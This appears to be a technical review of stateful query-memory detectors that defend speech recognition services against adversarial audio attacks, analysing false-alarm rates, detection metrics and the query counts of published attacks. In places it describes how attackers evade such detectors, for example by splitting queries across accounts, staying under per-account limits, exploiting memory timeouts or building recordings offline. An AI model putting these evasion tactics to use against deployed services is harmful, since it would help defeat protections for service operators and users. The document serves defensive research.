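3. Let M be the average distance between harmless inputs. By Markov's inequality, the share of distances above some level can't exceed M divided by that level. So 1 − p ≤ K_U · M / t, and t can be at most K_U · M / (1 − p).

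Together these give

r ≤ probability that |δ| ≤ (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − p)

For long inputs, |δ| is almost always close to β√d, so the limit stays near 100% until β√d exceeds (K_U / K_L) · M. Since K_U / K_L is at least 1, the limit drops only if the attacker's noise is larger than the average distance between two unrelated recordings. Attackers who want to go unnoticed use much fainter noise, and for them the theorem rules out nothing. The limit also barely depends on p when p is small, since cutting p from 0.1% to 0.0001% changes 1/(1 − p) only from 1.001 to 1.000001. The theorem is weak because it relies on Markov's inequality, which uses only the average distance, while false matches come from the few harmless pairs that are closest together.

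Hooda and colleagues suggest that a feature extractor with a larger K_U / K_L has the potential to detect more attacks, because a larger ratio raises the limit on detection. A good extractor has a large ratio because it shrinks the changes an attacker makes and stretches the differences between unrelated inputs, but an extractor that does the opposite also has a large ratio. Many audio fingerprints don't satisfy the assumption. For example, two recordings that differ only in volume have the same Haitsma–Kalker fingerprint, so K_L is zero, the ratio is infinite and the limit is 100%.

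They also tested two image detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, measuring false matches on up to a million images. Detecting more attack queries always increased false matches, and larger values of β made the trade-off worse. PIHA, which seemed to have the larger ratio, did better than Blacklight on large images, but that is only one comparison.

Larger noise lets the attacker evade detection more often, but the attacker learns less from each query. When the team followed gradients estimated with a larger β, the model's error rose less. Their theorem on this point is unsound, though the measurements don't depend on it. The proof covers only estimates that are too large, and with a small β the quantity they call the estimated gradient is usually far too small.

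### How different harmless queries have to be

These limits don't guarantee that a detector will catch anything. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition under which its image detector should work. The detector cuts each image into N overlapping segments, computes a hash from each, and keeps S of them as the image's fingerprint. It flags a query that shares more than T hashes with any one earlier query.

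Let D be the number of hashes, out of N, in which two images differ. The extended version of the paper, *Blacklight* (2020), treats the hashes as independent random numbers and derives an upper limit on Q(D), the probability that the detector flags the pair:

Q(D) ≤ Σ C(N − D, i) · C(D, S − i) / C(N, S), summed over i = T + 1, …, S

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the probability of drawing more than T shared hashes in S draws from a bag of N, of which N − D are shared. For small colour images the detector uses N = 3,053, S = 50 and T = 25, which gives:

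| Hashes that differ | Shared hashes expected among the 50 | Upper limit on Q(D) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | over 99.999% |
| 50% | 25 | 44% |
| 80% | 10 | about 4 in 10 million |
| 90% | 5 | under 1 in a trillion |

In their experiments, the actual rate stayed close to this limit. Guaranteeing detection requires a lower limit, and their argument for one is weak. They treat the two fingerprints as independent draws, but two independent draws of 50 from the same 3,053 hashes share fewer than one hash on average, even for identical images. The real detector always keeps the 50 top-ranked hashes, so identical images share all 50.

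Li and colleagues conclude that the false-positive rate approaches 0 and the detection rate approaches 1 if harmless queries differ from one another far more than attack queries do. A large gap isn't enough by itself, because the detector's threshold must also fall inside it. If attack pairs differ in 1% of their hashes and harmless pairs in 20%, the gap is twentyfold, but a detector with a threshold above 20% still flags both.

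They define the harmless difference as the smallest difference between any two harmless queries, so it falls to zero if one customer submits the same file twice. As evidence that attack queries differ less than harmless ones, they report that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of images. Random pairs show how far apart harmless queries typically are, but the condition depends on the closest pair.

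### Averaging the scores or looking for one match

How well a whole service detects attacks depends on its alarm rule as well as these pairwise rates. Guo and colleagues' detector averages the similarity over its memory, so in the earlier example, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, near-duplicates had to fill more than a quarter of the memory to trigger the alarm. Suppose a service keeps one memory for all its customers and receives a million queries a day. An attack of 1,000 queries spread over the day makes up 0.1% of the traffic and raises the mean from 0.1 to 0.1008. A longer memory doesn't help, because the attack's share stays the same. A service that uses the mean therefore still needs a separate memory for each account.

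An attacker can evade this by opening more accounts. In an example from Li and colleagues, an attacker targeted a service protected by Chen and colleagues' image detector and switched to a new account after each detection. The attack took 328 queries, and the service answered 322 of them. If the attacker knows that the service closes an account after about 50 attack queries, they can avoid detection by sending only 30 from each account.

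A rule that raises an alarm on any single match, as Blacklight's does, works no matter which account sent the earlier query. But every stored item is another chance of a false match. Daugman, in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, works out the effect for biometric systems that search a database for a matching person. The chance of no false match in one comparison is 1 − p, so the chance of none in n independent comparisons is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one is

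1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ n · p, if n · p is small

In his examples, a system with p = 0.1% has an 18% chance of a false match in a database of 200 and an 86% chance in one of 2,000. A speech service with a million stored fingerprints would need p to be one in a billion to keep false alarms at about 0.1% of harmless queries. The formal analysis of Blacklight gives a false-positive rate per pair but doesn't calculate the rate for a whole database. If harmless images differed in 80% of their hashes, the rate would be 4 in 10 million per pair, and about a third of harmless queries would match something in a database of a million. If they differed in 90%, false matches would no longer be a problem.

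The number of comparisons made in a day grows with the square of the traffic. *Searching for Doppelgangers* makes this point about biometric databases using the birthday problem. N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is why a group of 23 is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. A million queries form about 500 billion pairs, and if p is one in a billion, about 500 of those pairs match falsely. At a million queries a day, a service that clears its memory every night would have about 500 false alarms a day, and one that always keeps the last million queries would have about 1,000. If traffic doubled, the service with the nightly reset would have four times as many false alarms as before.

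A slightly stricter threshold can make up for a much larger memory if very similar harmless pairs are rare enough. In the iris recognition system described in *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, lowering the threshold from 0.33 to 0.29 reduces the odds of a false match from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 13 billion. According to the page, this is due to the randomness of iris patterns, which other biometrics don't share. Recordings sent to a speech service probably don't either. If one harmless query in a thousand is a second upload of a stored file, the single-match rule has a false-positive rate of at least 0.1% at any threshold.

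A compromise is to require several matches. With a million stored queries, independent comparisons and a target of 0.1%, the highest allowable p is:

| Matches required | Highest false-match rate p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion |
| 2 | 45 in a billion |
| 10 | about 3,000 in a billion |

Chen and colleagues use a related rule that averages the distances to the 50 nearest stored queries from the same user. Requiring more matches allows a looser similarity threshold, but the service answers more attack queries before raising an alarm. The comparisons also aren't fully independent, because a podcast episode that resembles one earlier episode will probably resemble many others.

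### False alarms per query and per block

A false-positive rate means little without its unit. Chen and colleagues count their 0.1% rate per query. Guo and colleagues use the same figure, but their detector makes one check for every 75 queries in their evaluation, and they don't make clear whether the 0.1% applies to each query or each check.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a million harmless queries a day would produce 1,000 false alarms if the rate applies to each query, but only about 13 if it applies to each of the 13,333 blocks of 75 queries. Devil's Whisper, an attack on commercial speech services, takes about 150 queries, and the detector raised about 1.7 alarms per attack of this kind. Ten such attacks a day would therefore add about 17 correct alarms.

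| Unit of the 0.1% rate | False alarms per day | Real alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1,000 | 17 | 2% |
| Block of 75 queries | 13 | 17 | 56% |

The 2% somewhat understates the detector's performance, because a detector that checked every query would raise many more than 1.7 alarms during an attack. But those extra alarms would all come from the same ten attackers. If the service counts each attacker once and each false alarm affects a different customer, 10 of the 1,010 people flagged are attackers, or 1%.

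Axelsson used Bayes' theorem to show how much the rarity of attacks matters. If π is the share of events that belong to attacks, and r and f are the detection and false-positive rates per event, then

share of alarms that are real = π · r / [π · r + (1 − π) · f]

Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of the alarms are real. If the detection rate falls to 70%, 58% of the alarms are still real. But if detection stays perfect and the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only 2% are real. Axelsson expected that staff would then learn to ignore the alarms. For a speech service, too, reducing false alarms is likely to matter more than catching the last few per cent of attack queries.

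The term "false positive rate" can mislead. Lee and colleagues use it in one experiment for the share of harmless sequences that the detector flags, and in another for the share of flagged queries that are harmless. The second measure depends on how many attacks the test contains. The two rows of the table above would have false positive rates of 98% and 44% by the second definition, though both have a rate of 0.1% by the first.

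Their own detector reduces false alarms with a second test, which allows a looser similarity threshold. Once the detector has at least 15 similar queries, it compares the model's confidence, on each query, in the label given to the first one. During an attack this confidence tends to drift, because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones. Similar pictures from a surveillance camera should show no such pattern. The detector applies the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether values in a series correlate with earlier ones, and raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.025. About 2.5% of series with no pattern should fall below that level by chance, so 1,000 false alarms from the similarity test would shrink to about 25.

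A speech service could do the same with its recogniser's internal confidence, even if it returns only text to customers. The test would be less reliable for customers whose recordings change gradually, such as someone who uploads, in pieces, a long meeting in which the speaker moves away from the microphone.

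## How many queries attacks on speech systems need

A stateful detector can only recognise an attack from the queries it receives, so a short attack gives it little evidence. Published attacks on speech systems range from those that need no queries to one that needs about 300,000 for a single recording. Guo and colleagues tested their audio detector on four attacks that, by their count, take between 150 and 5,000 queries. However, three of the four run on the attacker's own computer and would never send a query to a speech service.

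### Three attacks that need a copy of the model

CommanderSong, by Yuan and colleagues, uses gradients to adjust a song until the speech sounds that Kaldi detects in it match those in a spoken command, frame by frame. In the 20-second clips from their listening study, the attack altered only four or five seconds in the middle. Successive versions of such a clip are therefore identical for at least three quarters of their length, so a fingerprint can easily match them. Yuan and colleagues measured the attack's computing time, which was less than two hours for most songs.

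Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech also follows gradients, for up to 5,000 steps when the carrier is speech and 20,000 when it is classical music.

The third attack comes from Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. It relies on auditory masking, in which a loud sound stops people from hearing a quieter one at a nearby frequency. The attack puts the disturbance where the recording will mask it. It could make the recognizer transcribe any full sentence the team chose, with a 100% success rate. A version designed for loudspeakers worked in simulated rooms but not fully in real ones. According to Guo and colleagues, the attack needs about 5,000 queries and 24.8 hours per recording.

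These "queries" are steps of an optimisation that uses gradients computed directly from the model, so the attacker can run all of them in private. Estimating the same gradients from a service's answers would take far more than 300 or 5,000 queries. No commercial service will therefore receive these attacks in the form Guo and colleagues tested. Their experiments still show whether a fingerprint recognises a long series of realistic disturbances to one recording, but they are weaker evidence of how many real attacks a service would catch.

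### Devil's Whisper

The fourth attack, *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), does query commercial services. It used text-to-speech software to produce ten voice commands in 14 voices, then changed the speed and added noise. It sent about 1,500 of these recordings to a speech service and used those transcribed correctly with high confidence to train a small local model to imitate the service on the ten commands. It then built the disturbance by alternating between the local model and Kaldi, occasionally sending an intermediate version to the service to see whether it worked. In one search for "clear notification", Amazon's service first returned "I don't", then "notification", and finally the whole command.

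They also tried attacking the services with recordings built on Kaldi alone. The number of commands that worked, out of ten, shows what the queries contributed:

| Speech service | Kaldi alone | Kaldi and the local model |
|---|---|---|
| Google, phone call model | 10 | 10 |
| Google, voice command model | 0 | 10 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 10 |
| Amazon | 1 | 4 |
| IBM | 3 | 10 |

More queries did not make up for leaving out the second model, Kaldi. When the team trained a local model on 5,100 queries and used it alone, only one of four commands worked on Google's service.

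Guo and colleagues give 150 queries for this attack, a tenth of the original figure, possibly because they divided the 1,500 queries by the ten commands. *PhantomSound* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which is by a different group from the detector's designers, spreads the queries over ten commands in this way and adds about 100 per command for testing intermediate versions.

The 1,500 training queries are spoken commands, many at different speeds, and fingerprints based on spectral peaks match poorly when speed changes. The trial queries should match closely because they are versions of one song, but there are only about 100. Guo and colleagues tested their detector on this attack with music clips, so their 150 queries were probably trial versions of songs. If so, their result doesn't show whether the detector would detect the training stage.

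### Searches that take tens of thousands of queries

Attackers who have no model of their own run the longest searches. In *Targeted Adversarial Examples*, Taori and colleagues (2018) used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered recordings, selects the most promising and varies them to make the next generation. When the recordings get close to the target, the attack switches to estimating gradients. It succeeded 35% of the time after 3,000 generations. It needed the scores from the last layer of DeepSpeech's network, which a closed commercial service doesn't reveal.

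Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021) removed that requirement in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*. Their attack, Occam, uses only the final transcript. A recording can contain nearly 100,000 numbers, so Occam divides them into groups and improves each group with an evolutionary search. It had a 100% success rate against speech recognition services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, at an average SNR of 14.37 dB, and needed about 30,000 queries per recording.

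Zheng and colleagues also compiled query counts for earlier attacks. Their figures often disagree with those of Guo and colleagues:

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Count by Guo and colleagues | Count by Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong | Gradients | 300 | 100 |
| Carlini and Wagner | Gradients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qin and colleagues | Gradients | 5,000 | Not listed |
| Devil's Whisper | Transcripts and confidence values | 150 | 1,500 |
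| Occam | Transcripts | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| SGEA, a gradient-estimation attack | Model scores | 78,000 | 300,000 |
| Taori and colleagues | Model scores | 150,000 | 300,000 |

The two query counts for Taori and colleagues' attack correspond to 50 and 100 recordings per generation, so they may differ because they assume different population sizes. If failed searches also use the full budget, even the lower count means about 430,000 queries per success. These figures are precise enough to distinguish an attack that makes 100 queries from one that makes 100,000, but not to compare attacks whose counts are within a factor of two or three.

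Adversarial examples are harder to find for speech than for images when the attacker sees only the final answer, because a speech system can return nothing, which doesn't show the attacker how to change the audio. PhantomSound reports that Google's image service labelled a blend of a cat picture and a dog picture as a cat with 89% confidence. Google's speech service returned nothing for a mix of recordings of "stop" and "backward". In the paper's tests on two versions of DeepSpeech, a standard image attack that starts from random noise and needs an answer to every query never succeeded.

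Query fees do little to discourage long searches. PhantomSound gives a price of $0.024 per minute for Google's service, so 30,000 five-second queries would cost $60.

### How the trail became shorter

PhantomSound cuts the number of queries by adding short speech sounds to a spoken command, which moves the transcript towards the target in small steps. It also reuses each gradient estimate several times. Untargeted attacks took about 300 queries on average, ranging from 215 on Amazon's service to 345 on Google's. Targeted attacks averaged between 1,229 and 1,997 queries, depending on the service. These averages include queries spent on failed attempts.

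That is about 95% fewer queries than Occam's 30,000, but the tasks were easier. Most of the targeted attacks changed one word, for example from "turn right" to "turn left". The success rate was 68%, and the search for "call 911" failed on Google's and IBM's services.

The PhantomSound team also measured how much inside information saves. They ran untargeted attacks on two versions of DeepSpeech, with the same limit on the disturbance:

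| What the attacker can see | DeepSpeech 1 | DeepSpeech 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 90 queries | 75 queries |
| The model's scores | 206 queries | 197 queries |
| Only the transcript | 185 queries | 226 queries |

A service that hides its confidence values may therefore gain little against this attack, which does about as well with the transcript alone.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *SMACK*, reached similar numbers with a very different method. Their attack changes the intonation and rhythm of a spoken sentence instead of adding noise. It uses a generative model to adjust them until the recogniser returns the attacker's phrase, while a person still hears the original words. It succeeded in 84.9% of cases across five recognisers, and successful attacks took 1,157 queries on average. An earlier noise-based attack needed 9,620 for the same recordings and phrases. SMACK worked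 more often when the attacker's phrase sounded like the original sentence.

A detector could probably catch an attack from 1,157 queries if it could match them to one another, but changes in pitch and timing may prevent a peak-based fingerprint from doing so. One of the neural fingerprints that Altwlkany and colleagues tested works well despite shifts in pitch, which is a reason to prefer it for detecting attacks like SMACK.

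Other attackers use their queries to learn about the target. *More Simplicity for Trainers, More Opportunity for Attackers* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents VoxCloak, an attack on speaker recognition, which identifies people by their voices. VoxCloak first uses a few hundred queries to identify the target's feature extractor, the part of the system that turns a voice into numbers. It then builds any number of adversarial recordings offline. Ge and colleagues report 33 times fewer queries than attacks that rely on the final decision. Occam needs about 10,000 queries for speaker recognition, so a 33-fold reduction would bring that to about 300.

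With both VoxCloak and the training stage of Devil's Whisper, the detector has to act before the attacker has built any adversarial recordings. The queries at that stage may not need to resemble one another. Varied recordings may even work better for learning how a system responds to many voices, and they would pass as ordinary use in a similarity search.

### Attacks that send no queries

Zheng and colleagues also built a version of Occam that creates its recordings without querying the target. They played the recordings through a loudspeaker to Apple Siri, Microsoft Cortana, Google Assistant, Amazon Echo and an iFlytek system. The attack succeeded 52% of the time on average. The SNR was 9.65 dB, so the disturbance was much louder than in the version with 30,000 queries, but listeners still recognised the command in only 6.4% of the recordings after hearing them once.

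In 2021, attacks that used no queries seemed less reliable and louder than query-based ones, although part of the difference comes from playing the sound through the air. By 2024, the zero-query attack by Fang and colleagues matched the 100% success rate of Occam's query-based version, at an SNR about 7.5 dB higher.

Adversarial audio still transfers unevenly between systems. CommanderSong's recordings for "open the door" and "good night" worked every time on two iFlytek products, but those for "airplane mode on" worked 66% of the time on one product and never on the other. Yuan and colleagues also tried songs on DeepSpeech, but none fooled it.

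Transferred recordings can also stop working when the target changes. The Devil's Whisper recordings fooled Siri in January 2019 but not from July onward. After such a change, an attacker who depends on queries may have to start a new search, producing another series of queries that a defender could detect, while one using the method of Fang and colleagues can build new recordings offline and try again.

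An attacker can also search offline if the company runs a public model such as Wav2Vec, which *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) attacks.

### What a memory of 75 queries can catch

With one check for every 75 queries, as in Guo and colleagues' evaluation, the length of an attack determines how many chances the detector gets. If one account sends all the queries, the attacks fill this many complete blocks:

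| Attack | Queries to the target | Blocks of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | 150,000–300,000 | 2,000–4,000 |
| Occam | 30,000 | 400 |
| PhantomSound, targeted | 1,229–1,997 | 16–26 |
| SMACK | 1,157 | 15 |
| PhantomSound, untargeted | 300 | 4 |
| Devil's Whisper, trial versions for one command | 100 | 1 |
| Fang and colleagues | 0 | 0 |

A detector can stop Occam even if most of its checks miss the attack. If it had a 5% chance of recognising each block, independently of the others, the chance of missing all 400 would be about one in 800 million. With only four blocks, it would miss the attack 81% of the time. A detector that is good enough against the attacks of 2021 may therefore be too weak against those of 2023.

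The trial stage of Devil's Whisper fills the memory once, with about 25 queries left over. A shorter memory would allow an earlier alarm but need a higher threshold. An attacker who splits 100 queries between two accounts never fills either account's memory, but would need more than 400 accounts to do the same with Occam's 30,000 queries.

The speed of the service also affects how long an attack takes. PhantomSound reports a wait of 0.29 seconds for each answer from Google and 26.3 seconds for each from Amazon. If the attacker waits for every answer, 75 queries take 22 seconds on Google's service and 33 minutes on Amazon's. A service as slow as Amazon's that deleted fingerprints after half an hour would never have 75 of that attacker's queries in memory.

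### Judging the recording when there is no trail

How well a single-recording detector fills this gap depends on what the attacker changed. Yu and colleagues tested a detector that transcribes the opening of a recording on its own and compares the result with the opening of the full transcript. They gave it 100 recordings from their own attack, 100 noise-based adversarial recordings with the same phrases, and the originals.

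The detector's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.92 on the noise-based recordings and 0.534 on SMACK's. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial recording as more likely to be adversarial than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. A detector for synthetic voices did no better, classifying 113 of 120 SMACK recordings as genuine human speech.

Simple transformations of the sound, which WaveGuard relies on, also give mixed results. PhantomSound tested several as defences on 1,190 of its adversarial recordings. Halving the sampling rate left 92.4% of the attacks working on Microsoft's service, 87.5% on Amazon's, 71.4% on IBM's and 63.3% on Google's. Removing high frequencies hardly helped. When an attack survives, the transcript may not change at all, in which case a detector like WaveGuard would miss it.

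Voice assistants can also check whether a sound comes from a person or a loudspeaker. One such check, Void, accepted fewer than 15% of the recordings from Devil's Whisper and from Carlini and Wagner's attack, though the test used only 10 and 20 recordings, respectively. PhantomSound plays its disturbance while the victim is speaking, and three checks of this kind accepted it 95% to 100% of the time. A transcription service can't use these checks if its customers upload songs, films or broadcasts.

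Single-recording detection and query memory therefore each catch only some of the attacks that the other misses. Fang and colleagues' attack leaves no trail of queries, but it adds a disturbance to the recording that a single-recording detector might find. SMACK is harder to catch because its recordings sound natural enough to pass the single-recording detectors that Yu and colleagues tried, and its changes in pitch and timing could also hide more than a thousand queries from a peak-based fingerprint.

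## Experiments on speech recognition: results by attack, recording type and length

Guo and colleagues published the only known test of a query memory on speech recognition. They ran four attacks against their detector, two on music and two on speech, and counted the alarms. They reported an average detection success rate above 90%, but this rate doesn't measure the share of attacks that the detector caught. The detector reached it across all four attacks only after the team added faint noise to the queries.

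### The recordings and the attacks

For the music tests, the team obtained the 100 songs that CommanderSong and Devil's Whisper had used. The songs last about five minutes each and include pop, rock, classical and light music in several languages. The team cut 125 clips of three or four seconds from random places in each song and added random noise to some of them. After the team discarded unsuitable clips, 10,553 remained.

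This collection is in effect a sample of 100 songs, so it has less variety than its size suggests. At three seconds each, 125 clips add up to 375 seconds, which is longer than a five-minute song, so many of the clips must overlap.

The speech tests used Mini-LibriSpeech, a small public collection of people reading audiobooks aloud, without its very short or very long recordings. The detector had a memory of 75 queries in all the tests and a separate alarm threshold for each collection.

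CommanderSong and Devil's Whisper used the music clips as carriers. The two attacks on speech were Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech and the masking attack from *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, which hides its disturbance under louder sounds. All four fooled their recognisers in 98% to 100% of cases. The table shows averages per attack, with the detection success rate (DSR) that Guo and colleagues calculated:

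| Attack | Carrier | Queries | Alarms | DSR | SNR at first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong | Music | 300 | 3.92 | 98.00% | 7.38 dB |
| Devil's Whisper | Music | 150 | 1.7 | 84.74% | 18.41 dB |
| Masking attack | Speech | 5,000 | 56 | 84.00% | 40.97 dB |
| DeepSpeech attack | Speech | 1,000 | 11 | 82.50% | 13.02 dB |

### Alarms raised and attacks caught

The formula for the DSR is

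DSR = (alarms · memory length) / attack queries

For Devil's Whisper, the DSR is 1.7 · 75 / 150, or about 85%. The detector makes one check for every 75 queries, so an attack of 150 queries can raise at most two alarms. The DSR is therefore the share of possible alarms that the detector raised. Guo and colleagues describe it as the probability of finding adversarial behaviour, which makes it sound like the share of attacks caught.

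An average of 1.7 alarms per Devil's Whisper attack means the detector could have caught anywhere from 85% to 100% of the attacks. It would have caught 85% if it raised both alarms in those attacks and none in the rest. It would have caught all of them if it raised both alarms in 70% of the attacks and one alarm in the other 30%.

Some Devil's Whisper attacks took almost 80 queries to push the similarity above the threshold. The detector would miss such an attack at the 75th query and catch it at the 150th, which suggests the true share is towards the upper end. But a carrier with few stable peaks could produce low scores throughout an attack, and the detector would then miss it completely. Guo and colleagues don't report how many attacks they ran or how many set off no alarm.

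The DSR also counts queries left over after the last check. The DeepSpeech attack's 1,000 queries fill 13 blocks of 75, with 25 left over, so even a perfect detector would have a DSR of only 97.5%. Counting only complete blocks gives:

| Attack | Complete blocks | Alarms | Share of blocks with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong | 4 | 3.92 | 98% |
| Devil's Whisper | 2 | 1.7 | 85% |
| Masking attack | 66 | 56 | 85% |
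| DeepSpeech attack | 13 | 11 | 85% |

The small differences between the last three attacks disappear. CommanderSong has the highest detection rate with 300 queries, so Guo and colleagues' own results don't support their statement that the rate is remarkably higher for attacks with more than 1,000 queries. A longer attack gives the detector more checks but doesn't make each check more reliable.

*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a study of image classifiers, uses almost the same measure. Its detector looks for attackers who make a classifier do a different job for free, for example by surrounding medical images with a pattern that makes an animal classifier sort them. The detector empties its memory after every alarm, because the service would block the account and the attacker would have to open another. An alarm requires k stored queries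 and one new one, so there can be at most one alarm for every k + 1 queries. In the paper's example, k = 3, so ten queries can produce at most two alarms.

Under that rule, an audio attack of 150 queries could produce only one alarm at k = 75, because two would take 152 queries. Guo and colleagues' detector averaged 1.7, so it must work slightly differently. But counting accounts is useful for audio too, because it is a better measure of what an attack requires than the DSR is. If a service closed the account at every alarm, and each new account behaved like the next block of 75 queries, a Devil's Whisper attacker would lose about two accounts per recording, a CommanderSong attacker about four and a DeepSpeech attacker about 11.

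The DSR also depends on which queries count as part of the attack. Zheng and colleagues, who designed Occam, give a higher query count for Devil's Whisper than Guo and colleagues do, and their figure matches the attack's 1,500 training queries. If those queries set off no alarms and the 150 that Guo and colleagues counted came afterwards, the DSR for the whole attack would be 1.7 · 75 / 1,650, or about 8%, even though the detector's performance on the last 150 queries would be unchanged.

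### How loud the disturbance was at the first alarm

Guo and colleagues also measured the SNR at the first alarm. The disturbance's amplitude was then about 43% of the carrier's for CommanderSong, 22% for the DeepSpeech attack, 12% for Devil's Whisper and 0.9% for the masking attack. They prefer a high SNR here because it means the detector responded while the disturbance was still faint.

That reading works if the disturbance grows during the attack. In Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, the disturbance shrinks for much of the search, because the attack lowers the limit on it each time it finds a solution. Their finished speech recordings had an average SNR of 31 dB, compared with 13.02 dB at the first alarm. The disturbance was thus roughly eight times stronger at the first alarm, although the two teams may not have measured amplitude in the same way. The low SNR probably means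 that the detector raised the alarm early, before the attack had reduced the disturbance.

The DeepSpeech attack had the smallest total disturbance of the four, with a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of 0.37. The figures were 0.80 for the masking attack, 2.60 for Devil's Whisper and 23.62 for CommanderSong. Yet only CommanderSong had a lower SNR than the DeepSpeech attack at the first alarm.

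These measurements support at most a rough ranking, because they are inconsistent with each other. The square of the Euclidean length can't exceed the sum of the absolute changes multiplied by the largest single change. For CommanderSong, the square is 558, but the sum is 346.85 and the largest change is 0.24, which gives a product of only 83. Guo and colleagues say they normalised the numbers but don't explain how, so they may have scaled each measure differently.

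The paper attributes the masking attack's high SNR of 40.97 dB to auditory masking, but only the second of the attack's two stages uses masking. The first stage starts with no disturbance and looks for a small one that fools the recogniser. The detector makes its first check when the search is 1.5% of the way through its 5,000 queries. If the first alarm came that early, the SNR was high because the search had barely begun and the disturbance was still faint.

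A service most needs the alarm to come before the attacker has a working recording. The first check comes a quarter of the way through an average CommanderSong attack and halfway through Devil's Whisper, which leaves time to stop both. The DeepSpeech attack is harder to judge because it may find a loud but working recording early and spend the remaining steps making it quieter. Guo and colleagues don't report how many attacks had already succeeded by the first alarm.

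### Music, speech and pauses

The average DSR was 91.37% on music and 83.25% on speech. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of usable peaks. Music has few silent stretches and a wide range of frequencies at almost every moment, so peaks cover the whole spectrogram. Speech has many pauses, which contain too little sound to produce many stable peaks.

*On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (Chen, 2022) gives an example of how much larger the disturbance is, relative to the recording, during a pause. The sound wave ranged from −0.27 to 0.22 while the person was speaking and stayed below 0.0008 during a pause. The attack, FakeBob, could change each number in the recording by up to 0.002, which is less than 1% of the speech at its loudest but at least two and a half times the level of the pause.

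A peak finder that picks the strongest point in each neighbourhood also finds peaks in pauses, but most of these come from the disturbance and can move when the attacker changes it between queries. Suppose a fingerprint has 100 peaks, 40 of them in pauses. If 90% of the peaks in the spoken parts stay in place between queries, but only 10% of those in the pauses do, then two queries share 54 + 4 = 58 peaks and have a similarity of 0.58. In a music clip without pauses, the similarity would be 0.9. If unrelated recordings have a similarity of 0.1 and the threshold is 0.3137, the detector would need 34 near-duplicates in its memory to raise an alarm for the speech, compared with 21 for the music.

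This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Guo and colleagues ran each attack on only one type of recording, so the difference in DSR between music and speech could equally be a difference between attacks. Almost all of it comes from CommanderSong, since Devil's Whisper also used music and had nearly the same DSR as the two attacks on speech. Running one attack on both types would have been a fairer test, and Carlini and Wagner had already shown that their attack works on classical music as well as speech.

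Altwlkany and colleagues' tests better support the underlying idea, since their peak-based fingerprint did only about half as well on noisy speech as on noisy music. However, their background noise was much louder than the disturbances most attackers add.

The same pauses make an attack easier to find for a detector that examines one recording at a time. Chen's detector measures the energy at high frequencies, for instance above 7 kHz, in each short frame and keeps the smallest value:

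E = the minimum over all frames m of Σ |S(k, m)|², summed over the frequencies k above the cutoff

Here S(k, m) is the short-time Fourier transform at frequency k in frame m. In a clean recording, the quietest frame usually falls in a pause and has almost no energy at these frequencies. FakeBob's disturbance resembles white noise and fills every frame. In Chen's example, E was 7.7 · 10⁻⁶ for the original recording and at least 1.9 · 10⁻³ for the adversarial version, about 250 times as much. The detector flags a recording if E is more than three standard deviations above the average for trusted recordings.

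In tests against FakeBob on two speaker verification systems, the detector raised no false alarms and missed 0.053% of the adversarial recordings on one system and none on the other. It took at most 3.4 milliseconds per recording. These systems don't transcribe speech, but the detector uses only the sound, so it should also work in front of a speech recogniser. It needs a quiet background, though: a song may have no quiet frame, and street noise would raise E just as an attack does. A service that receives both music and speech could use this kind of check where pauses weaken the fingerprint.

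### Faint noise and the claim of over 90%

The average DSR of the four attacks is 87.31%. Guo and colleagues get above 90% in a second experiment, in which the defender adds noise to each query before computing its fingerprint:

| SNR of the added noise | CommanderSong | Devil's Whisper | Masking attack | DeepSpeech attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 dB | 98.00% | 84.74% | 84.00% | 82.50% | 87.31% |
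| 100 dB | 98.00% | 84.74% | 84.75% | 82.50% | 87.50% |
| 75 dB | 98.00% | 84.74% | 87.75% | 93.75% | 91.06% |
| 50 dB | 98.00% | 84.74% | 94.50% | 97.50% | 93.69% |
| 25 dB | 98.00% | 84.74% | 94.50% | 97.50% | 93.69% |
| 0 dB | 92.50% | 75.00% | 15.00% | 22.50% | 51.25% |

Noise at 150 dB has about one 32-millionth of the recording's amplitude and would be lost in a 16-bit sound file, so the first row is the same as adding no noise. At 50 dB, the noise is still very faint, with about 1/316 of the recording's amplitude. At 0 dB, it is as strong as the recording, and detection drops sharply, especially on speech.

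The improvement comes entirely from speech, since noise never raises the DSR for either music attack. Devil's Whisper never exceeds 84.74%, so Guo and colleagues' statement that the rates are all above 90% is true only of the averages. At 50 dB, the average for speech is 96%, higher than the average for music. The DeepSpeech attack's 97.5% is the highest rate possible, since it corresponds to an alarm in all 13 complete blocks. If these results hold up, the advantage of music disappears once the defender adds a little noise.

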